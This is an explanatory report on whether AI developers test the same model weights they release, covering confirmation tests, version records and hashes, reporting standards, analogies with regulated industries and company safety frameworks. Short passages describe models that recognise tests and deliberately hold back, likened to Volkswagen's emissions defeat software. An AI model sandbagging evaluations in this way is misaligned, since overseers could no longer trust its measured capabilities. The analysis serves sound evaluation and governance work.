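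A blind comparison of answers is a better use of a few days. For o3-mini, 46 biology experts compared models' answers with answers written by other experts. A developer could show such experts answers to the same questions from the tested checkpoint and the final version, and ask which would be more useful in the laboratory. If they chose the final version in 100 of 200 independent comparisons, the developer could be fairly sure that experts would prefer it less than 56% of the time. This would be good evidence that the advice had not improved much, but not that a novice would do equally well with either version.

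The developer can repeat part of the red teamers' work by keeping every prompt that succeeded against the old checkpoint and trying it on the final weights within hours. This will show whether old attacks still work, but not whether the retraining created new weaknesses, so a few people should also look for new attacks on the final version.

If the fast tests don't track the results of a human study, passing them doesn't justify continuing to rely on that study. The developer then has to rely on a wide margin from the threshold, add the stronger safeguards anyway, or limit access until it finishes a new study.

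### How a run can mislead

Almost any new version will pass a test that is too easy, because if the checkpoint already scored 97%, the new version can't score 5 points higher. OpenAI said its test of detailed questions about biological threats was reaching this point with o3-mini.

A fault that keeps scores at zero can hide a real difference between two checkpoints. o3-mini scored 0% at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI suspected that the cause was poor instruction following and confusion about tools. Two checkpoints with that fault would both score 0% even if one were much better at programming.

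An average can also hide a large improvement on the hardest tasks, where it matters most. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, only 45 of the 500 tasks would take a person more than an hour. In the 500-task example above, if the final version solved eight more of these 45 tasks and the same number of the others, its average would rise by 1.6 points and it would pass, even though its score on the hard tasks had risen by about 18 points.

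Losses on some tasks can cancel gains on others. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, and in 128 of them the two had solved different tasks. This may be acceptable for an ordinary product. But when the tests are for dangerous abilities, losing one method of attack doesn't make up for gaining another, so the developer should read through the newly solved tasks even when the total hasn't changed.

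A higher score may also come from training on the test. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Before dismissing a higher score, the developer should test the model on new tasks, since it may have gained real skill as well.

Models that recognise tests are harder to assess. If a final version recognised the test and held back as much as Astra did when OpenAI told it to, it could hide a real rise of 16 points. The developer can count how often each version mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An unexplained fall in ability should lead to more testing, just as a rise would.

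Using the same tools for both versions can underestimate the newer one's abilities. Testers may have spent weeks adapting their prompts and programs to the old checkpoint's mistakes, and the new version may need different ones. Outside testers may also not know which tool formats the model was trained with. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR gave its lack of information about these formats as one reason why its result for o1 was not an upper limit.

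Testers can address this by testing the final weights twice, once with the old set-up and once with the best set-up they can find for the new version. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the checkpoint scored 44. The final weights score 43 with the old set-up and 52 with the new one. The model appears not to have improved when tested with the old set-up, but the developer should act on the second score because it is above the threshold.

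## Recording and disclosing which weights were tested

Even after a good confirmation run, outsiders can't judge the results unless they know which weights produced each score. In the original o1 system card, OpenAI used one name for two sets of weights, and Mowshowitz matched two of its results to the wrong version.

### What a system card should record

The developer should give each tested version its own name and never reuse it. A table should link each test to a version, because one card often covers tests of several versions. The developer should describe what it changed after each test and explain why it still relies on the older results. If it corrects the card, it should date the correction and state what it replaced.

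The hypothetical developer with the eight-week schedule could do all this in half a page. Suppose its model is called Heron, day 1 is 2 March, and the release is on 26 April.

| Version | Description | Tests | Start of fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-0319-H | Helpful-only version of the 19 March checkpoint | Uplift study, virology quiz | 7c1e09ab |
| Heron-0402 | Checkpoint from 2 April | Outside evaluation | e2580f4d |
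| Heron-0412 | Final weights, released 26 April | Automated ability tests, attacks on refusals | 91b3d6c7 |
| Heron-0415-H | Helpful-only version of the final weights | Automated ability tests, virology quiz | 0ad47e32 |

Below the table, the developer would write:

> After 19 March, we trained the model for 24 days on coding, tool use, instruction following and refusals. The uplift study still applies because Heron-0415-H scored 1.2 points higher than Heron-0319-H on the same 500 virology questions, and the upper limit for the rise is 4.5 points, below the 5-point margin we set in advance. The first edition of this card said the outside evaluators used Heron-0412. We corrected this on 3 May to Heron-0402, the version they used. Their scores stay the same.

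A sceptic could fairly object that the training in instruction following might have made Heron better at teaching a novice, which a quiz doesn't measure. A reader could raise this objection only if they knew what had changed and which test the developer was relying on.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. To meet the minimum requirement on model versions, a developer must list the versions it tested, say whether any was identical to the released one, and state which version each test used. It must also say whether each version had all the safeguards of the released model. A developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions gets full credit only if it also estimates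 how much their capabilities differ from the released model's.

Because there is no established method for estimating how the tested and released versions differ, McCaslin and colleagues accept almost any reasonable estimate. The developer can run both versions on a benchmark that isn't too easy for them, or describe, even briefly, the differences in training and their likely effects. OpenAI's amended o1 card would therefore probably get full credit for its biology benchmarks, although OpenAI only described the later changes as incremental and didn't measure them. Because the standard is about the quality of reporting, a developer can meet it by publishing a weak argument.

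The standard includes a sample entry for an imaginary model, with a date and time for each tested version. One date, 15/12/2024, puts the day first and another, 1/20/2025, puts the month first, so the near-final version's date, 1/11/2024, could mean 1 November or 11 January. Developers should write out the month to avoid this ambiguity.

A more serious limitation is that the first version of the standard covers only benchmarks. Apart from some preliminary guidance on uplift studies, it leaves out the tests that need people, which are the ones developers are most likely to run on an old checkpoint.

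*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and none of the reports met the other seven. The level of detail also varied from test to test within a single report.

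The scores of o1 and o3 on a virology test show why a developer should record the version of the test as well as the version of the model. OpenAI's o3 report gave both models 59% on a form of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder form, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. An easy form of a test could hide a difference between two checkpoints in the same way.

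### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Under dangerous capability tests, it notes whether a company released the same model version that went through its final round of safety tests. The table compares the latest edition, from July 2026, with the one from December 2025.

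| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Same version (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Same version (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | Same version (GPT-5) | Same version (GPT-5.5) |
| Z.ai | Same version (GLM-4.6) | Same version (GLM 5) |
| Meta | No statement (Llama 4) | Same version (Muse Spark) |
| Google DeepMind | No statement (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Changed after testing (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
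| xAI | Same version (Grok 4) | No statement (Grok 4.1) |
| DeepSeek | No statement (R1) | No statement (V4) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No statement (Qwen3-Max) | No statement (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
| Mistral | Not in the index | No statement (Mistral Large 3) |

Four of the nine companies met the criterion in July. xAI had met it in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition but not in this one. It did not return the institute's survey this time, so the change may reflect missing information rather than a change in practice.

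Google DeepMind's entry is too generous. The company told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" after testing, and chose the survey answer for companies that had described all such changes in their documentation. But it added that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them, and pointed instead to a fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship model under its safety framework. Readers can't learn from that report what the company changed in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the answer for undescribed changes would have fitted better.

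In the survey appendix, the answer under OpenAI's name begins with "No" and goes on to discuss Gemini, so the institute seems to have pasted Google DeepMind's answer into the wrong column. That answer also contradicts the grading sheet, which lists OpenAI as having released the tested version. The index would benefit from a dated correction.

Meeting the criterion is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only the final round of tests. GPT-5 met it, although SecureBio had tested a version dated 13 July 2025, 25 days before the release. A developer could run its uplift study on an old checkpoint, repeat only two quizzes on the final weights, and still truthfully report that it released the version tested in the final round. Z.ai met the criterion without publishing any details of dangerous capability tests and got an F for risk assessment, while Google DeepMind didn't meet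 it and got a C+. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

### What a fingerprint can prove

The fingerprints in the Heron table are the first characters of a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The chance that two different files share the same full string by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to make two match on purpose.

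A company can safely publish the hash because nobody can work out the weights from it. Computing the hash is also quick. A trillion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 2 terabytes, which a computer reading 2 gigabytes per second can hash in about 17 minutes.

If the tested file and the release file have the same hash, their weights are identical. The weights may still be the same if the hashes differ, because saving the same numbers in another file format changes the hash. The developer therefore has to settle the format and order of the files before computing the hashes. A mismatch also doesn't show how much two versions differ. A helpful-only version always has a different hash from the released model, so a hash can't show that it is a good stand-in.

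Anyone can download an open model's weights and check their hash. Readers can't do this with a closed model, so they have to trust the company, which could test one file and publish another file's hash with the scores, by mistake or on purpose. Publishing the hash when testing starts makes a later switch harder to hide, but only if someone outside the company can eventually examine the files.

Even when an honest company publishes two matching hashes, they describe only files in storage. They don't show which file the company's servers have loaded, or whether the servers compress the weights as they load them. They also don't cover the system prompt, filters, tools or reasoning budget. Some processors can sign a record of the software they are running, which could in principle tie a hash to a working server, but the company would have to set this up on every server and include the settings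 in the record.

A company may also serve different versions to different users, for example to compare them. If 5% of requests go to a second version, an outsider would need to make 59 requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and would probably not recognise it from one answer.

### How outsiders can check

The earliest check is to give outside testers the release candidate. They can find a fault while the developer still has time to fix it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. They can also test what the model does without its safeguards. In the index's survey, OpenAI and Meta reported giving testers a helpful-only or base model, and Google DeepMind reported giving them a version without the relevant filters. None of the three chose a higher level in the survey, direct access to the model's internal activity or weights. Outside testers of those releases therefore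 could not have computed a hash of the weights, and had to trust that the model they reached through the company's interface was the one it would release.

Testers with early access also lose some freedom to publish. OpenAI told the institute that testers need its approval to publish results from before a release, but that outsiders who test the public model independently do not. METR said OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside findings and has the final say over them.

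Re-testing the public model avoids both problems, because the tester examines the same model customers use and can publish without anyone's permission. In *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author propose that an existing organisation assign this to a team of one to three people. The team would prepare a set of automated tests and run it whenever a company released a major model without a substantial system card. The proposed starting set is two biology tests, a hacking test and an automated search for misaligned behaviour.

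The main weakness of re-testing is that it starts after the public already has the model. Refusals and filters also block some answers, so a low score may show only that the safeguards worked. An outside tester with early access can learn more by running a set of questions on the release candidate, repeating them on launch day and looking for differences too large to be luck. This works only if the developer hasn't trained the model on the questions in the meantime. Google DeepMind said it doesn't log outside testers' prompts, and OpenAI said that, on request, it can avoid keeping them if technically feasible.

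An auditor inside the company could establish much more than either kind of tester. It could compare the hash of the file used in each test with the hash of the file on the servers, and read the settings and training records. It could also check whether the company's list of late changes was complete. But an audit covers only a limited period, so the auditor would have to return or have continuing access to the server logs.

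The auditor also needs to be independent. The only outside testers of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI listed as having no financial ties to it were METR and the American and British government institutes. Google DeepMind pays its testers, but said the payments don't depend on their conclusions. Being paid doesn't make a tester dishonest, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

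Developers have little reason to omit a version table because of cost, since their own systems should already record which checkpoint each test used. But cost is a serious obstacle to independent testing. Mahajan and the co-author call it the main one, though they report interest from possible funders. They spent $6,000 when they accidentally ran one benchmark, LAB-Bench, on GPT-5.2 Pro. At that price, four tests on one version of a model would cost $24,000, and comparing the release candidate with the public model would double that. Most models are much cheaper to run than the Pro versions. One reader objected to their plan for a different reason, saying that outsiders who test dangerous abilities may be doing free work for the military.

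Companies have good grounds for withholding details that could help an attacker, such as a biology question or a way around a filter. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues went further and proposed requiring companies to give approved government bodies their test results from before and after safeguards were added. Companies have less reason to withhold a version's name, date and hash, which would not help an attacker. A full account of late training might help a competitor, but the developer could publish the general kind of training and show an auditor the rest.

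A version table adds little work, and McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common format would make reporting more efficient for teams already under intense time pressure. Delay matters most for checks by outsiders, whose testing before release can take weeks, but governments are starting to ask for that time anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a *Financial Times* report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way of approving models, with the National Security Agency and the American testing institute helping to set the standards. If officials examine a model before release, they could also watch the company compute the hash of the tested file and check it again at launch, which would add less than an hour each time.

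## How other industries tie the tested product to the one sold

Makers of aircraft, cars, medical devices and drugs also test early examples of a product and sell later ones. Their regulators want to know whether the tested example matched the design, whether the factory keeps to that design, and whether anyone has changed the design since the test. AI developers mainly face the problem of changes made after the test, because copies of a model's weights are exact.

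### Aircraft

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it after inspections and tests. The current rule, *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires the maker to show before an official test that the test aircraft's materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the type design, the drawings and specifications that define the product. Regulators call this check a conformity inspection. The maker may not then change the aircraft before presenting it for the test unless the FAA agrees. A companion rule on flight tests, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), requires the maker to show that the complete aircraft conforms to the design before those tests begin.

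Test aircraft are rarely exact copies of the design. Under the British rule *21.A.33 Inspections and tests*, the maker gives the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) a statement of conformity that lists every way the test article may differ from the design and explains why the differences won't affect the results. Under the guidance in the CAA's *AMC 21.A.33 Inspections and tests*, the maker must update the statement if it changes the test article or the measuring equipment before the test. The test set-up also must not make the article perform better than the design would, or hide a way it could fail.

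An AI developer could write a similar statement for each checkpoint it tests, but only after training is finished. An aircraft maker can compare the test article with existing drawings, but a developer testing a checkpoint in March has no equivalent description of the model it will release in April, so it can't list the differences yet.

US regulators check production separately from design. A production certificate lets a maker build to the approved design under a quality system that the FAA has accepted, and each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major, and the maker must show that the changed aircraft still meets the requirements. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have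 to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the maker needs a new type certificate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A conformity inspection checks whether an aircraft matches its design, but not whether the safety analysis still describes that design. A mismatch between the analysis and the design was part of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It also needed signals of both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

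Boeing's engineers rated a mistaken activation of MCAS during normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because they assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct it. A more serious rating would have required more analysis and made it harder to justify relying on a single sensor.

Flight tests in early 2016 showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, roughly quadrupled its limit to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing judged that the earlier hazard rating still applied.

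On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS.

Several official investigations examined how the change had got through:

- Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, found that the simulator tests behind the hazard assessment had never included MCAS moving the stabiliser to the new limit of 2.5 degrees.
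- The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated a mistaken activation by itself, without the false warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.
- The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, found in October 2019 that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.
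- The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the expansion, but that key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training had not.

Boeing's mistake with MCAS was to keep an old assessment after changing the system it covered. Comparing the airliners that crashed with the final design would not have revealed this, because they had the version of MCAS that Boeing intended to sell. OpenAI made the same kind of judgement about o1 when it decided that its earlier results still applied after further training. Its judgement was probably right about the risk ratings, and an error would have had different consequences, but in both cases the organisation that made the change also decided that the old evidence was good enough.

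The comparison is imperfect because Boeing's engineers knew exactly what they had changed. They could write down the old and new limits, and anyone who saw both could have asked for a new assessment. An AI developer knows what data it trained on, but has to run tests to find out which abilities the model gained.

Repeating the original simulator tests on the new version of MCAS might not have been enough either, because those tests left out the confusing warnings. Repeating a dangerous capability test has the same drawback if the test uses weak elicitation. Before the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once for each high reading.

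### Cars

Many countries outside the United States approve cars under a 1958 agreement (third revision, United Nations, 2016). The maker submits a type of vehicle or part to one country's approval authority, and other countries that apply the same regulation accept the result. A technical service, usually an independent laboratory, carries out or supervises the tests. The maker then certifies that each vehicle it sells is "identical with the approved product".

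A single vehicle type can include many versions, with different engines, weights or equipment. The authority must therefore test the version that will do worst, and record why it chose that one. The maker may offer a test vehicle it will never sell, if the vehicle combines several of the most unfavourable features. The same reasoning supports judging a training run by the highest score any checkpoint got on a dangerous capability test. Identifying the worst case is easier for cars, because an engineer can usually tell that the heaviest version will be the hardest to stop. An AI developer often can't tell which checkpoint will be best at hacking until it has tested them all.

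Before it grants approval, the authority checks the maker's quality controls to make sure that later vehicles will match the tested one. This check is the first step in what the agreement calls conformity of production. The maker then tests vehicles or parts at agreed intervals and keeps the records for up to ten years. If a sample fails, the maker must take more samples and fix the production line. The authority reviews these controls at least once every three years, and its inspector may pick samples at random for physical tests. The authority must suspend or withdraw the approval if vehicles on sale fail the technical requirements and the maker doesn't correct them within three months, or six if the other countries accept an extension.

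Car makers must also report any change to the details of an approved type without delay. The authority, and not the maker, decides what happens next:

- If the change is unlikely to make the vehicle appreciably less safe or more polluting, and the vehicle still meets the rules, the authority issues a "revision", which updates the documents.
- If the change requires more inspections or tests, the authority issues an "extension".
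- If the change goes further, the authority may require a new approval.

Each extension also changes the approval number. In the United Nations example E4\*58R00/00\*0004\*02, the final 02 marks the second extension of the fourth approval the Netherlands issued under Regulation 58. The number therefore distinguishes an extended approval from the original, whereas the first o1 system card used one name for two sets of weights.

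A car can be identical to the one tested, software included, and still behave differently on the road. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that detects a test for dangerous capabilities and performs below its ability would cause the same problem, even if nobody had programmed it to do so.

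### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its inspection programme that a medical device maker first establishes that its design is safe and effective, then shows that its factory can reproduce the design consistently. Since 2 February 2026, the rules for both steps have come largely from ISO 13485, an international quality standard that the FDA adopted in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024).

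The standard separates verification, which checks that a device meets its specifications, from validation, which checks that it does its job for the people who will use it. For example, weighing a portable device is verification, and having a rescue crew carry it is validation. *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system* (eCFR) applies the standard's design and development clause to all medium- and high-risk devices and some low-risk ones, including any automated with software.

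Validation is the closer parallel to an uplift study, and a device maker must carry it out on "representative product" before release. In the earlier US rules, quoted in Johner Institute's *Design validation*, this meant "initial production units, lots, or batches, or their equivalents". Under ISO 13485, the maker can still use equivalents, including a late prototype, but must record why it chose the units it tested. AI developers do roughly the same when they call a checkpoint representative, except that an inspector can ask a device maker for its reasoning.

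Without adequate records, a company can test the right product and still be unable to prove it. Ofni Systems, a software company, reposted an FDA warning letter to the maker of a device called the LVT100. An employee had told inspectors that the company used initial production units in both of its validations. The company couldn't prove this because neither report included the devices' serial numbers and it had kept no production records for them. The FDA didn't have to show that the company had tested the wrong devices. A system card that doesn't identify the tested checkpoint would likewise fail to show that the developer tested the released model.

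If the maker later changes the design, it has to work out how significant the change is, then review it, verify or validate it as appropriate, and approve it before putting it into use. Tartal's FDA training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, give the example of a device that must now fit in the pocket of a life vest. The maker measures production units, tries them in the vests, then has staff use them in real conditions. For high-risk devices, the FDA also inspects the maker before approval. If an inspector finds a change that seems to have needed a new clearance or approval the maker never applied for, the inspection gets the most serious initial classification.

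The original American medical device rules, from 1978, covered manufacture, packing, storage and installation, but not design. An FDA study of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989 later found that better design controls might have prevented 44% of them. Even for physical products, checking that the factory made good copies left out a large share of the problems. Congress gave the agency power over design in 1990, and the resulting rules took effect in 1997.

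The FDA also lets makers of devices that use AI get some future changes authorised in advance. The maker describes the planned changes, the tests it will run on them and the results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could likewise list its planned late changes when it sets the margins for its confirmation run.

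### Drugs

A drug company may test one version of a tablet in its main clinical trials and then want to sell another, perhaps with different inactive ingredients or made in a larger factory. Repeating the trials could take years, so the company usually runs a bioequivalence study, which tests whether both versions deliver the same amount of drug into the blood at about the same rate.

In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, in random order. Researchers measure the drug's highest concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the new version's average to the old one's, with a 90% confidence interval. The versions count as equivalent if both intervals lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for a ratio because 125% is 1 divided by 80%.

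A tablet can fail this rule even if its average exposure is within the limits, because the whole interval has to be within them. Suppose 24 volunteers take both versions, and each person's exposure varies by about 20% from one occasion to the next. If the new tablet gives 95% of the old one's exposure on average, the interval is about 86% to 105%, and the tablet passes. If it gives 88%, the interval is about 79.8% to 97.1%, and the tablet fails because the lower end is below 80%. The non-inferiority tests described earlier also require the interval to stay within a limit, but a drug has a limit on each side because too little may not work and too much may be harmful. European regulators narrow the range to about 90–111% for some drugs where small differences in dose are dangerous.

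Regulators usually expect the batch tested in this study to contain at least 100,000 tablets or a tenth of a full production batch, whichever is larger, so the company can't use a specially made handful. Once the drug is on sale, the company tests every batch for identity and strength before releasing it.

After a change, the evidence required depends on its likely effect. FDA guidance from 1995 on ordinary tablets sorts changes into three levels. A very small change in inactive ingredients needs little more than routine tests. For a larger one, the maker may have to compare how quickly the old and new tablets dissolve in the laboratory. The largest changes generally need a new bioequivalence study in people. For the dissolving test, regulators often use a similarity score called *f*₂:

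*f*₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + *D*))

where *D* is the average squared difference between the two tablets in the percentage dissolved at each time point. A score of 50 or more counts as similar. If the tablets differ by 10 percentage points every time, *D* is 100 and the score is just under 50.

Drug companies can replace a clinical trial with a study of blood levels, and can sometimes replace that study with a laboratory test. Similarly, AI developers want to use a quick virology quiz instead of a new uplift study. For drugs, the substitution has a scientific basis. If the same active ingredient reaches the blood in the same amounts and at the same rate, it should have the same effect, however the tablet was made. Nobody has shown that two models with equal quiz scores will help a novice equally in a laboratory.

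### Children's products

Under US rules, a manufacturer that makes a "material change" to a toy or other children's product must send samples to an outside laboratory and can't issue a new certificate until the product passes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1107.23 Material change* (2012) defines a material change as one in design, manufacturing or the source of parts that a careful manufacturer knows, or should know, could affect whether the product meets the safety rules. The manufacturer must also keep a description of every material change, with the test results, for five years. In *Material Change Testing*, the regulator, CPSC, advises firms to retest even if they only think they may have made such a change.

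The word "could" in the definition sensibly requires a manufacturer to test a new paint for lead even without evidence that the paint contains any. Applied to AI, the same definition would make a further round of reinforcement learning on computer tasks a material change for hacking tests, even if the developer expected no improvement.

A toy maker can often test only the part it changed. If it switches paint, it can combine a test of the new paint with the old results for the rest of the toy, as long as the new paint doesn't affect whether the other parts comply. An AI developer can to some extent treat a filter or a search tool as a separate part, but it can't treat a round of training that way.

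### How well the comparison holds

Much of the regulation of physical products deals with variation between copies. The tools that cut brake discs wear out, and one batch of tablets may be damper than the next. Copies of a model's weights don't vary like this. The Johner Institute similarly says that medical software sold without a device has hardly any production aspects to consider. Factory reviews every three years would therefore add little to AI safety. Random checks on the running service would be more useful, since a company can compress the weights or change the settings after the test.

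The industries' rules on design changes are more relevant. They differ in who makes the decision and how precisely they define an acceptable difference.

| Product | Who decides whether a change needs new tests | What counts as close enough |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The maker and the FAA, under rules on minor and major changes | The changed design meets the airworthiness rules |
| Cars | The approval authority | The vehicle still meets the UN regulation |
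| Medical devices | The maker, subject to inspection and, for some changes, FDA approval | The device still meets its specifications and its users' needs |
| Drugs | The maker, following the regulator's published categories | For large changes, blood levels within 80–125% |
| Children's products | The manufacturer, which must take due care | The changed part or product passes an outside laboratory's tests |
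| AI models | Usually the developer | No agreed measure |

AI developers can't apply the drug limits directly to test scores. If a checkpoint completes 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, a 125% limit would allow the released model to complete 50%, which might be well past a capability threshold. If the checkpoint completes 4%, the limit is 5%, a difference too small for most tests to detect. If it completes none, no increase is acceptable. A percentage limit suits blood levels because doctors know roughly how a drug's effect depends on its concentration, but no such relationship is known between a test score and the harm someone could do with the model.

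Car and aircraft regulators also rely on engineering judgement, so an agreed number isn't essential. Engineers usually know which properties a new brake or wing part will affect, though the 737 MAX shows that they can still be wrong. Published training runs give AI developers less reason than these engineers to be confident about what a late change to a model will do.

For its own confirmation run, a developer needs to compare the results of quick tests with those of uplift studies, and this comparison could be the start of an agreed measure. But developers would need both kinds of result from many models before they could set a limit as confidently as a drug regulator does, and each comparison would require a new group of participants.

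## What company frameworks, codes and laws require

As of December 2026, none of the main company frameworks, codes and laws on frontier AI clearly requires a developer to run dangerous capability tests on the exact weights it releases. Most require some assessment of "the model" before release but leave the developer to decide whether a checkpoint counts as the model. They differ more in what a developer must do if it keeps training after the tests.

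A hypothetical case shows how these requirements differ. Suppose a large American company finishes its tests on 1 December 2026. The checkpoint it tested scores 44 on a hacking test, and a score of 50 would require stronger safeguards. The company then gives the model two more weeks of reinforcement learning on computer tasks, takes three days to decide whether to release it, and releases it on 18 December in California, the European Union and elsewhere. The model's scores on general benchmarks have risen by 2 points. The company doesn't know that the released model would score 51 on the hacking test, and a good rule would require it to find out.

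### Company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Of these, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic handle late training in quite different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the policy behind the o1 ratings. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version, which appears to be current.

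Under OpenAI's framework, tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of "the deployment candidate model", meaning the release candidate. Testers may estimate this from a version with different weights that rarely refuses, and they should use the highest settings and the best available tools. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert red teaming, is needed only if the company's internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

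OpenAI's rule for updates is looser. It covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (distilled models are trained on another model's outputs). In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model it fine-tunes, distils or quantises from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. A developer may not have such a reason until it has tested the model.

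The framework also applies to any updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. In the invented case, a model 6 points below the line that has just had two weeks of training on computer tasks surely has that chance, so the better reading is that the company must repeat the hacking test. The company could still call those two weeks an incremental update and point to the small rise in general benchmarks. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, and an outsider can't appeal.

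OpenAI has some freedom even where its framework seems binding. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It then released Astra as Critical, apparently without updating the framework first.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, has a more detailed procedure for late changes. The company fully assesses a new frontier model, testing for each kind of danger, before first deploying it externally. It may skip this assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

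Google DeepMind defines checkpoints as the same model if their abilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". A full assessment of an early checkpoint can therefore count as an assessment of the model. OpenAI used in effect the same argument when it defended its o1 results by pointing to a shared base model. Google DeepMind also promises further checks on new versions, which makes its definition less of a problem.

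The company runs its main check after each round of post-training. It compares the new checkpoints' origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores with those of the last fully assessed checkpoint. It "may" also run lightweight versions of its dangerous capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company also believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

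This procedure would make the company in the invented case check the new weights, but probably not for hacking ability. A 2-point rise on general benchmarks would hardly count as material, and the lightweight hacking test that would reveal the 51 is optional. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" a little below the dangerous level, because a model might otherwise cross that level before its next full assessment. An alert set at 42 would have gone off when the checkpoint scored 44, but one set at 46 would not have.

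Anthropic has moved furthest from assessing one model at a time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the original policy set required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, made company-wide Risk Reports central instead, to be published every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also discuss how that model changes the analysis. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports.

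This comparison is with the models in the last report, but the danger in the invented case comes from a difference between the tested checkpoint and the released model. The company could conscientiously discuss the new model using the checkpoint's score of 44 and never learn that the released model scores 51. Outside review might help, because a reviewer could ask which weights produced each score. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April.

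### Separate frameworks for the law

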